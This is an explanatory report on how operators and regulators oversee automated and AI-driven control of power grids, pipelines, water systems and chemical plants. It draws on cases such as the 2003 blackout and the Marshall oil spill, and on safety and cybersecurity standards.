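Nobody has published a complete count of the water systems attacked. Minnesota reported attacks on more than 30, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports nine more in Michigan. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026), by a security consultant, warns against adding up the published figures, because some are counts of reports to the FBI and others are counts of systems that were affected or only exposed.

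The damage stayed local. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Systems Being Investigated*, report that Braham, a city of about 1,700, lost its well and treatment plant and for a time had only the water in its tower. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, kept its system running with no effect on water levels or quality. Most of the affected utilities in WaterWorld's account did the same by switching to manual operation. Less automated utilities have the advantage of simple plants and staff who still know how to run them by hand, but they could lose it if they automate further without practising manual operation.

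Learned control could also undo the protection that water systems get from being split among many separate utilities. Small utilities can't build their own models, so they would probably buy them from a vendor. If one cloud service set the pumps for 500 towns, there would be a single point of control for all of them, even if each town's water system had a different owner.

### What EPA can require

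America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community drinking water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and update an emergency plan every five years, but federal law doesn't set a cybersecurity standard for them to meet. The assessment has to cover automated systems, which would include a learned controller. Business Law Today's *EPA Warns Water Utilities Against Cyberattacks* gives assessment deadlines of 31 December 2025 for systems serving 50,000 to 99,999 people and 30 June 2026 for those serving 3,301 to 49,999, with emergency plans due six months later.

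Braham is too small for this requirement to apply. Plymouth is in the group with the 2025 deadline, but the attackers still breached its systems. Hinchman reports that EPA has identified the lack of cybersecurity risk assessments for wastewater and small drinking water systems as a critical gap, and that EPA says it has limited legal authority to close it.

In March 2023, EPA issued a memorandum telling states to check cybersecurity during sanitary surveys, their regular inspections of water systems. A critic in Insurance Journal's *States Must Include Cybersecurity in Water System Audits, EPA Says* (2023) objected that the inspectors often lacked the knowledge to audit cybersecurity. Arkansas, Iowa, Missouri and water associations challenged the memorandum in court. The court suspended it in July, and EPA (2023) withdrew it in October, leaving such reviews voluntary.

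In August 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let EPA assess systems and order them to fix serious weaknesses, and would add $300 million a year in funding. A rival House bill from 2025, H.R. 2594, would have an organisation made up largely of utilities write the rules for EPA to approve, much as NERC does for the power grid. Neither bill had advanced by late August, according to Ampyx Cyber. Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, reports that the Republican who chairs the Senate's environment committee called the attacks frightening but saw more resources as the solution.

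For now, most of the federal effort is voluntary help. EPA says it directly eliminated 350 vulnerabilities in 2025, in a sector of nearly 170,000 systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes a six-month programme of free assistance that began in Texas on 31 August. The 2027 budget request would cut about 65% from the CISA work that includes technical assistance to infrastructure owners.

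## How control-room operators rely on software and alarms

In most of the systems described so far, a person in a control room can approve or override what the software does, or switch it off, but almost never sees the equipment. A grid operator learns that a line has failed from a screen, an alarm or a telephone call, and can't respond without one of these. A blackout in 2003 and an oil spill in 2010, neither of which involved machine learning, are the best documented cases of operators who had full authority to act but wrong information about their equipment.

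### What a grid operator sees

Measurements of power, voltage and breaker positions reach the control room every few seconds. This telemetry contains small errors and has gaps, so the state estimator works out the most plausible condition of the whole network. It looks for the state $x$ (the voltages across the network) that minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{\big(z_i - h_i(x)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $z_i$ is a measurement, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter should read if the state is $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's typical error.

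For example, suppose two identical lines connect the same two substations. Their meters read 152 and 146 MW, and a third meter reads 304 MW for the total. These readings can't all be right, because identical lines carry equal power and the first two readings add up to 298 MW. If the meters are equally reliable, the best fit is 151 MW on each line.

The calculation needs a correct map of which lines are in service. Suppose one of the two lines trips, the other now carries all 300 MW, and nobody updates the map. The program still treats the flows as equal, so its best fit is 150 MW on each line, which is wrong by 150 MW for both. A mismatch this large warns the operator that the data or the map is wrong, but it doesn't show which line to check.

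Contingency analysis starts from the estimate and simulates the loss of each important line or generator in turn. If each of the two lines can carry 250 MW, neither is overloaded at 151 MW. But losing one would put 302 MW on the other, so the operator should reduce the flow in advance. Grid operators call a network that can survive any single loss "N-1 secure".

Alarms direct the operator's attention to changes. A status alarm signals that a breaker has opened or closed, and a limit alarm signals that a measurement has gone out of range. Without alarms, an operator would have to keep scanning hundreds of displays. The learned state estimator that NREL researchers proposed would run before contingency analysis, so an error in it could affect every later check.

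### The blackout of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, the local utility, monitored and operated the lines in northern Ohio. MISO, the regional coordinator, was supposed to spot dangers that crossed company boundaries. Both lost important software that afternoon, before the first critical line failed.

| Time | Event | What the control rooms knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a poor result because its map shows a dead line as in service | An analyst fixes the map by 13:00 but forgets to restart the automatic runs |
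| 14:02 | Another line trips, in a neighbouring area | MISO's map still shows it in service |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop | Nobody tells the rest of the control room |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | FirstEnergy and MISO don't realise |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | MISO phones FirstEnergy four minutes later about an overload |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips for good | A FirstEnergy operator reports the alarm failure to IT staff a minute later |
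| 16:04 | MISO's tools are fully working again | The cascade begins about two minutes later |

FirstEnergy's alarm program had stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The server running it failed at 14:41. A backup server took over all the programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and their checks showed every program running, but the alarms were still frozen.

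FirstEnergy's control room looked calm, with chart recorders drawing a flat line at the last valid value. Some screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The system mostly kept collecting valid measurements, and operators could still send commands to equipment, but they didn't know they needed to. When the neighbouring utility AEP phoned about a line that had tripped and reclosed, the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

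NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) criticises the operators for taking more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm system, although no new alarms had arrived during that time. By then they couldn't easily repair it. A complete restart would have temporarily left them with even less information, and they decided the grid was too precarious to risk one.

FirstEnergy had time to act. The network was N-1 secure until 15:05, and although it wasn't for the next 36 minutes, no line exceeded its emergency rating in that time. Investigators later concluded from modelling that cutting off 500 MW of FirstEnergy's customers, about 4% of its load, before 15:41 might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which had already touched a tree, but would have prevented the later loss of the Sammis–Star line, which set off the cascade. The blackout reached eight US states and Ontario, in an area served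 by 61,800 MW of power, according to FacilitiesNet's *Joint US Canadian Report Summarizes Action Taken to Prevent Blackouts*.

Working alarms might not have been enough. All three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, while carrying less power than their emergency ratings allowed. FirstEnergy also didn't routinely run contingency analysis after losing a line, so even if its operators had known about the first failure, they might not have known how serious it was.

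### How often the software fails now

Failures of this kind are still common, though they have recently done little damage. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 42 significant events in 2024 in which North American companies lost some function of an energy management system, up from 33 in 2023. In 27 of them, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid. None of the events cut off power to customers or caused the loss of a generator or transmission line.

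Between 2020 and 2024 there were 231 reportable outages lasting more than half an hour, nearly one a week across the continent. The average outage lasted 77 minutes. NERC calculates an availability of 99.992%, which means about 42 minutes of outage a year.

Software faults were the largest cause of outages, but some outages had mundane causes. In several cases the system ran at one control centre while the operators worked at another, and they lost all access to it when the connection failed. An expired software licence was one cause of these connection failures. Another company lost monitoring and control after it replaced a broken satellite clock and set up the new time source incorrectly.

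The problem MISO had in 2003 also persists in a milder form. Losses of state estimation or contingency analysis rose from six in 2023 to ten in 2024, mainly because of errors in how companies modelled neighbouring networks. Many companies have extended their models beyond their own territory to detect problems earlier, so they now use more outside data that can be wrong.

These figures predate NERC's June 2026 edition, which found the grid still reliable in 2025 but under more complex operating conditions (American Public Power Association, 2026). Backup systems also still need attention. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announces new advice based on a SCADA failover, the switch from a main system to its backup.

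On most days the grid is healthy, and losing the control-room software for an hour does no harm. The same loss is more dangerous on a day like 14 August 2003, when demand was heavy, a generator had failed and operators could not see the state of the grid, so a low number of software outages is only partly reassuring. That number also excludes cases in which the software worked but people misunderstood it.

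### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Such a misunderstanding let an oil pipeline leak for 17 hours. Line 6B, owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 pm on 25 July 2010. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), reconstructs what the control room in Edmonton did next.

The operator was in the last minute of a planned shutdown, when low pressure is normal. Alarms went off almost at once, including one from the leak detection system. The analyst responsible for that system blamed column separation, a gap of vapour that forms when the pressure in a pipe falls too low. The leak alarm then cleared, as it always did after a shutdown because the oil had stopped moving, but the operators took this as a reason to stop worrying.

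The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 am, and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. Company rules required a shutdown if staff couldn't resolve column separation within 10 minutes. A shift leader and the analyst on duty told the operator to keep pumping, and he did for about an hour. By the end he was pumping in 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had reached the far end since the restart. He told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking.

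In the leak equation given earlier, Enbridge's staff counted all the missing oil as oil stored in the pipe. Column separation would explain both the missing oil and the low pressure. It also made the leak software unreliable, so it seemed to explain the alarm too, and further alarms could not change their minds.

The shift started the line a second time at 7:20 and pumped for another 32 minutes. On the third shift, an operator found the sudden pressure drop in the previous evening's data. A regional manager still doubted there was a leak, partly because nobody had phoned the company about one. Residents had been reporting a strong smell to the emergency services since the previous evening. At 11:17 am an employee of another utility called Enbridge, which closed the valves a minute later. About 843,000 gallons had escaped, 81% of it during the two restarts.

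Enbridge had made this mistake before. The Tyee (2012) quotes the NTSB's account of a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, in which the control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. That accident led the company to adopt the 10-minute rule. The rule was a good one because it didn't require anybody to diagnose the problem correctly, but it failed in 2010 because people who were confident in their diagnosis could set it aside.

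Their confidence was partly understandable. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports three column separations on Line 6B in the preceding 12 months, and a safety expert's estimate that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. But they had much more evidence that morning than one alarm. Suppose that only one alarm in 100 is real, and that an hour of pumping without restoring the pressure is 50 times as likely with a rupture as with column separation. The odds of a rupture then rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about one in three, which is too high for anyone to restart a pipeline.

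FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that had stopped issuing alarms, while Enbridge's staff dismissed alarms that were correct. A more accurate leak detector, whether or not it used machine learning, would probably have helped at Marshall only if its record had led staff to take its alarms more seriously.

### Alarm floods

Two widely used references, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191, treat an average of about one alarm every 10 minutes as acceptable for one operator during normal operation. ISA-18.2 considers about two every 10 minutes the most an operator can manage, and it counts more than 10 in 10 minutes as an alarm flood.

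Alarm floods happen because one fault has many effects. When a pump fails, the flow drops, then the pressure, then the level in the next tank, and each sets off an alarm as it crosses its own limit. If an operator needs a minute to read each alarm and decide what to do, 40 alarms in 10 minutes leave 30 unread, and the important one may be among them.

The rupture at Marshall produced at least 11 alarms in its first five minutes, just over the threshold, and the operator was also responsible for three other pipelines. This may help explain the first misreading, but not the later ones, when several people discussed the same few alarms for hours.

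Engineers reduce alarm floods by removing alarms that need no action and suppressing those that follow from another alarm. A learned model could do this more flexibly by grouping related alarms and putting the likely cause at the top. Such a model would send no commands to equipment, but if it hid the wrong alarm, the operator could be unaware of a serious problem, much like FirstEnergy's operators when their alarm software failed before the 2003 blackout.

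### Approval by habit

Automation bias can make people miss a problem the machine hasn't flagged or follow wrong advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), some participants in a simulated flight task had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, they responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who worked without an aid.

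Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, ran an experiment closer to a control room, using a simulated process plant. They had 24 people diagnose faults with an automated adviser and recorded how much information each person looked at before accepting its advice. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check the least. Both experiments took place in laboratories, so the exact percentages may not carry over to experienced operators who know the equipment and face real consequences.

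Operators understandably get into the habit of accepting recommendations from a model that is usually right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 10 are wrong. An operator who catches three of the wrong ones still approves the other seven.

Checking each recommendation properly might take five minutes, or about 83 hours a year. The operator catches three mistakes in that time, one for every 28 hours of checking. An operator who accepts every recommendation without checking gets the right result 99% of the time. Under time pressure, most people will gradually start accepting everything, and their employer may see no difference in the results for months.

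A better model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If only 0.1% of recommendations are wrong, there is one mistake a year. Even if the operator gets so little practice that they catch only 10% of mistakes, the average is 0.9 bad actions a year, far fewer than seven. This comparison assumes that mistakes are independent and equally serious, which may be too generous. An outdated network map could make every recommendation wrong on the same afternoon, probably when the grid was already in trouble.

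Companies seldom know their catch rate, the share of wrong software recommendations that operators notice. They can easily record how many recommendations operators accept, but a high acceptance rate could mean that the advice is good or that operators accept it without reading it. A better test is to insert wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and count how many of them operators catch. If operators catch 9 out of 30, the estimated catch rate is 30%, although with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between 15% and 49%.

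### What helps

Explanations are the most popular remedy for overreliance on AI, but the evidence for them is rather weak. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Control-room software would probably help operators more by showing evidence that could prove a recommendation wrong, such as the age of the data and the size of the state estimator's mismatch.

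There is better evidence for training that includes failures of the tool. Bahner and colleagues exposed some participants to rare mistakes by the tool during training. Those participants checked its later advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to rule out following a wrong diagnosis. Warning operators that software can fail is cheaper but probably less effective.

Both accidents led to calls for more training. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) lists better training and certification of grid operators among the recommendations. Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* reports that the board cited inadequate training at Enbridge's control centre. These conclusions are reasonable, but they don't measure how much training would have helped. To help at Marshall, a simulator exercise would have had to teach staff to stop pumping while they still believed there was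 no leak.

Practice without the software should include more than operating equipment by hand. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The equivalent for a grid operator would be a session with the state estimator switched off or the alarms silently frozen, in which the operator has to notice the failure and work out the state of the grid from raw measurements and telephone calls.

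Some remedies don't depend on anybody's vigilance. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for the failure of its own alarm program. Sending a test alarm through the whole system every minute, with a separate device that sounds if the test doesn't arrive, would have caught the problem at about 14:15. This is the heartbeat described earlier for a model that controls a reactor. On Enbridge's pipeline, an automatic shutdown after 10 minutes of unresolved alarms would have enforced the company's rule, but it would also have caused more unnecessary stops.

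### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which oversees the state's utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reported the order under a headline that refers to an audit and quotes a warning about "growing dependency". The order opens an inquiry, so there are no findings yet on how much the companies depend on AI.

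The commission is concerned about invented answers, bias, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and warns of consequences for safety and reliability. Most of the uses that Utility Dive mentions have little to do with switching equipment. They include predicting outages and electricity use, inspecting equipment, analysing drone images of vegetation and serving customers.

The commission defines an AI system as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. This includes a forecast that indirectly controls generators. Read literally, the definition might also cover conventional contingency analysis, which operators have relied on for decades to predict overloads.

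The companies must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks. To judge how much operators depend on these systems, the commission would also need to know how often operators reject each system's advice, how many planted errors they catch in tests, and how long they could run the network safely with the system switched off.

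## Safety and reliability rules on who may decide

New York's order requires utilities to disclose how they use AI but doesn't limit what the AI may do. Those limits come from older safety and reliability rules, most of which never mention AI. Some require a person to make a decision. Others require only a safe result, such as keeping the flow on a line below its limit, and let the owner choose the method. The documents that discuss AI most directly are mostly voluntary.

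### A certified person at the desk

NERC's reliability standards are binding. One of them, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires transmission operators (the companies that run the high-voltage lines), balancing authorities and reliability coordinators to staff their real-time operating positions with certified people. A trainee may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. NERC classes any failure to staff a position this way as severe. Its glossary defines a system operator as an individual, so software can't be one, just as it can't be a controller under the US pipeline rules.

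A person can be at the desk without approving every command. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* offers reliability coordinators nearly the same choice.

NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a learned system can't issue one by itself. Other power companies must obey an Operating Instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If a learned system told a neighbouring company to open a breaker, and no operator had adopted the message, the company would probably have no duty under this rule to comply.

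The standard places no such restriction on a transmission operator's own actions. None of its requirements mentions AI, forbids a learned system from commanding the company's own equipment, or requires a person to approve each command. Automatic generation control already adjusts generators every few seconds without a person's approval.

Other requirements concern results or procedures. A company must not exceed the limits that guard against cascading outages for longer than each limit allows. It must also ensure that a person or system assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and start its operating plan if the assessment shows that a limit has been exceeded. Dated computer logs count as evidence, so software can do the assessment. A commenter on a draft asked for a more flexible interval when the grid was in a known state (NERC, 2014), but the current requirement has no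 such exception. A company that used a fast learned model for these assessments would need a backup method in case the model failed.

Operators also have the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment, so an operator could presumably refuse to let IT staff replace a learned state estimator during a storm. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* add requirements for the monitoring tools, including a device or program that alerts operators when the alarm software has failed. FirstEnergy had no such alert in 2003. Under NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, each company lists its own real-time reliability tasks and trains its operators for them. A company could choose to include working without an AI tool on its list.

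NERC's November 2024 white paper goes further than any of this and says the operator should have the final input. The paper isn't binding, and it is hard to apply literally because nobody has the final input on each signal from automatic generation control. It makes more sense as advice about decisions that operators now make themselves, such as shedding load or switching a line.

The certification standard doesn't apply to generator operators or distribution companies. An aggregator that can switch 1,000 MW of home batteries doesn't need a certified operator just because it controls that much power, although a mistake by the aggregator could disturb the grid as much as one in a transmission control room.

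### Licensed operators at nuclear plants

Under the licence conditions in 10 CFR 50.54, only a licensed operator may manipulate a US nuclear reactor's controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects its reactivity or power level. An operator must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Using other equipment that could affect the power level requires an operator's knowledge and consent. Automatic systems can still shut the reactor down, but US reactors generally don't follow the signals that automatic generation control sends to other power stations to raise or lower their output.

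The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has a scale for AI, in its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027.

| NRC level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No AI |
| 1, insight | A person decides with help from AI that doesn't affect plant safety or control |
| 2, collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a person checks them and carries them out |
| 3, operation | AI decides and acts under human supervision |
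| 4, fully autonomous | AI decides and acts without relying on human supervision |

Level 2 covers advisory mode and probably approved action, while level 3 resembles a closed loop with human override. The NRC calls the levels "notional" and uses them to prepare for applications it may receive, so they don't authorise anything. A level 3 system that changed reactor power would probably need an exemption or a new rule. Many level 1 uses, such as scheduling office work, don't need an exemption or a new rule.

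### How much a safety system must reduce the risk

Refineries and chemical plants address the most dangerous failures through rules that specify the results they must achieve. IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both are voluntary, but US and British safety regulators treat IEC 61511 as good practice, so a plant that departs from it should expect to justify its own method.

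The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that rarely has to act, the level depends on the probability that it fails when the plant needs it:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
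| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

In the steam-heated reactor described earlier, suppose something goes wrong once every 10 years that would cause an explosion if the safety system didn't cut off the steam. The company accepts one such explosion in 5,000 years. With $D$ as the number of demands on the safety system per year and $F$ as the accepted number of accidents per year, the safety function may fail with a probability of at most

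$$\text{PFD} = \frac{F}{D} = \frac{1/5000}{1/10} = 0.002$$

This is a risk reduction of 500 times, which falls within SIL 2.

Most of the failures in this calculation are physical. Suppose the shut-off valve sticks open about once in 250 years, and nobody can tell until the next test. If technicians test it once a year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance of finding it stuck when needed is about $\tfrac{1}{250} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.002$. Testing every two years doubles that. (A full calculation would add the sensor and the logic, which would push this design over its target.)

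### Why a learned model is hard to certify

Software that mishandles a particular combination of readings will do so every time, and a spare copy will make the same mistake, because the fault is in the code rather than in a worn part. IEC 61508 therefore relies on engineers to write down what the software must do, connect each requirement to the code that meets it, review the code and test it. The methods are stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs).

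The program for a conventional trip compares a temperature with a fixed limit, such as 155 °C, and engineers can test it just above and below that limit. A neural network that recognises a dangerous state from 50 measurements has no separate line of code for each requirement. Its behaviour comes from its training data, so engineers would have to show that the data covers the dangerous states, including ones the plant has never been in. Retraining changes the software, so much of the evidence has to be gathered again.

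Testing alone can't fill this gap. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for relay models, showing a failure probability below 0.002 takes about 1,500 independent demands without a mistake. At one demand every 10 years, that is 15,000 years of operation. Simulated demands are much quicker to produce, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

IEC 61508 does not ban AI, though people sometimes quote it as doing so. The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software design techniques, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a rating of "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A developer can still use a technique with that rating for a good reason that the safety assessor accepts. The entry covers AI that corrects faults, not learned models in general. The main obstacle to using AI is the rest of the standard, which is written for software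 with requirements that engineers can trace and check.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function. An AI system might make decisions inside the function, help engineers develop it, affect it indirectly from outside, or be separated and limited so that it cannot affect the function. The report also sorts AI into three groups: AI that engineers can assess with existing standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. A small, fixed model with a few inputs might belong in the first group.

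The technical report contains no requirements for manufacturers. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. That is a step towards something an assessor can check, but a specification is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires it.

### Optimisers outside the safety system

Learned controllers at plants such as Yokkaichi and Fadhili avoid most of these rules because they work outside the safety system. The safety analysis assumes that ordinary control will sometimes fail. Under IEC 61511, designers may not assume that an ordinary control system, however good, will cause a dangerous event less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If the independent safety system can handle dangerous events at that rate, the plant doesn't have to certify the software that chooses the setpoints.

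The owner still has to check that the new controller doesn't change how often the safety system has to act. If a learned optimiser ran the reactor so close to its limits that the safety system had to act once a year instead of once in 10 years, the expected frequency of explosions would rise to one in 500 years, even though the safety system was as reliable as before. To get back to one in 5,000 years, the owner would need a safety system with a failure probability of 0.0002, which means SIL 3 and probably a second shut-off valve. It would therefore be useful to publish the number of trips per year alongside a learned controller's energy savings, but none of the plant cases described earlier includes it.

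The safety system also protects only against the hazards that engineers identified. In the drifting sensor example, the true temperature stayed one degree below the trip point while a side reaction slowly produced gas. The federal rule 29 CFR 1910.119 requires US plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for managing changes to their process. That procedure is the natural place to check whether an optimiser will take the plant into conditions nobody has analysed.

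This arrangement suits a chemical plant better than a power grid, because shutting down a plant usually makes it safe. On a grid, when a relay disconnects a line or generator, its load shifts to the remaining equipment. If a learned dispatcher overloaded several lines, operators couldn't rely on the relays to prevent a blackout.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's binding AI Act of 2024 is the most direct attempt to regulate AI in infrastructure. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil refineries and chemical plants aren't on that list, though the Act's product-safety provisions may cover some of their equipment.

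The Act doesn't make clear which controllers count as safety components. Its definition includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, which could include a learned controller for chlorine dosing. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. On that narrower reading, ordinary dispatch software would fall outside the high-risk category even though its mistakes could cause a blackout.

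The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is running. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a closed loop with human override could comply. A model that acts in milliseconds is a harder case, because nobody can reverse its output in time. Oversight has to match the system's risk and autonomy, so fixed limits and a way to switch the model off might be enough.

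These duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. An amending law postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A utility that installs a learned controller in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the duties.

### What Montana removed

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required any company using AI to control critical infrastructure "in whole or in part" to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The company would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review it every year.

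MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement from Montana's bill. The final version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only that a company write a reasonable risk management policy after it starts using the system, taking a recognised framework into account. The Act sets no deadline, test or penalty for this policy, and a plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which records the governor's signature on 16 April, still describes the bill as requiring shutdowns.

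Even the remaining duty may not apply to much equipment. It covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the Act doesn't define. Colorado's 2024 AI law uses the same term for decisions about people, such as whether to give them a job or a loan. A court that adopted this meaning might conclude that opening a valve isn't a consequential decision.

The Act's main purpose is to protect the use of computers from government restrictions. State and local restrictions on lawful computing that infringe fundamental rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored". The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI and restore human control as an interest strong enough to justify a restriction. The final Act lists only the risk policy in its place, though the list isn't exhaustive. The Montana Code Annotated puts the infrastructure duty, *Infrastructure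 controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), in a chapter on state actions that affect private property.

### CISA's failsafe principle

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends roughly what Montana removed, but it is voluntary. Its fourth principle, on oversight and failsafe practices, is based on the premise that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It advises owners to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

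CISA also recommends an inventory of AI components and of anything that relies on them. The inventory would include systems that AI controls only indirectly, such as a dispatch program that uses a machine-learning forecast. Logs should record the AI under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. After an accident, investigators could then tell whether the model or the operator changed a setpoint, which is often unclear when both use the same account.

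The agencies warn that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that most international AI standards suit office computing better than OT. They also say it is still unclear whether methods for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

### Too slow or too strict?

It is easy to argue that these rules are too slow. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its infrastructure duties will begin 40 months later. NERC revised its certification standard in 2011 and next revised it seven years later, adding a footnote. Developers can replace a model several times in the years it takes to write a standard about it.

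Slow rulemaking does less harm to rules about results than to rules about people. A limit on the flow through a line applies whether a person, an optimiser or a neural network decides the flow, so it doesn't need rewriting for a new kind of model. NERC's standards require a certified operator at the desk, but they don't require a test of whether that operator could notice a learned system's mistake in time. Rewriting the standards for every new model would waste effort. A general requirement to test operators on failures of their own software would last much longer.

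The Montana Legislature was concerned about overly strict rules, and found that governments increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions on computing. Strict rules could also make equipment less safe. If a learned model could recognise a dangerous reaction ten minutes before a temperature switch would, people might die if it were kept out of the safety system because nobody could certify it. A person who must approve every action can also be slower and less consistent than the software.

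But the existing rules still allow considerable use of AI. The plant can connect the learned detector as an extra trip alongside the certified one and leave it out of the risk calculation. If the detector can only shut the reactor down and can't block the certified trip, its mistakes result in lost production and some extra restarts, which carry their own risks. After some years, the company could show an assessor a record of how the detector handled real demands. The rules restrict optimisers even less, and NERC's standards let companies automate their own equipment.

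The requirement that Montana dropped was also modest. It would have let AI control infrastructure without approval for each action, as long as the owner could switch the AI off and had tested how to keep operating without it. US pipeline companies already have to test their plans for manual operation every year.

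## Cybersecurity rules, network separation and cloud-hosted models

The safety and reliability rules rarely stop a model from controlling equipment. Cybersecurity rules are often a bigger obstacle because they can keep the model's commands from reaching the equipment. They matter most for cloud-hosted models, which run on a provider's computers and exchange data with the plant over the internet.

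### From a turbine to the cloud and back

Suppose the operators of a gas-fired power station want a cloud model to choose how hard each turbine should run. The plant's distributed control system collects temperatures, pressures and power output, and a historian on the site network stores them. The historian sends a copy to a second historian in a buffer zone, a small network between the control network and the business network. The buffer zone has a firewall on each side, and no connection passes straight through the zone. The second historian sends the readings to the cloud, where the model calculates the best output for each turbine and shows it on a web page.

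This arrangement gives the model no way to change a turbine's output. If an intruder alters the readings in the buffer zone, staff may get bad advice, but the turbines keep running on the plant's own measurements.

Closed-loop control also requires sending the model's answer back to the plant. A program in the buffer zone receives the new setpoint and passes it through the inner firewall to the DCS, which must be configured to accept it. Any link along this path could also carry a false setpoint, so the owner has to protect the cloud account, the program in the buffer zone and the DCS login. The owner also has to decide what the turbines do when the connection fails. If the setpoint changes only a few times a day, many owners can avoid this work by having an operator read it and type it in.

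This explains why plants send data out much more readily than they accept commands back, though nobody seems to have counted how many plants do either. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) reports that cloud use in grid operations is growing mainly in data analysis, AI, security tools, distribution technology and control systems for solar, wind and battery plants. The last of these uses can involve sending commands to the plants. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* (Folkerth, 2026) says some smaller companies already run their power stations' control centres in the cloud.

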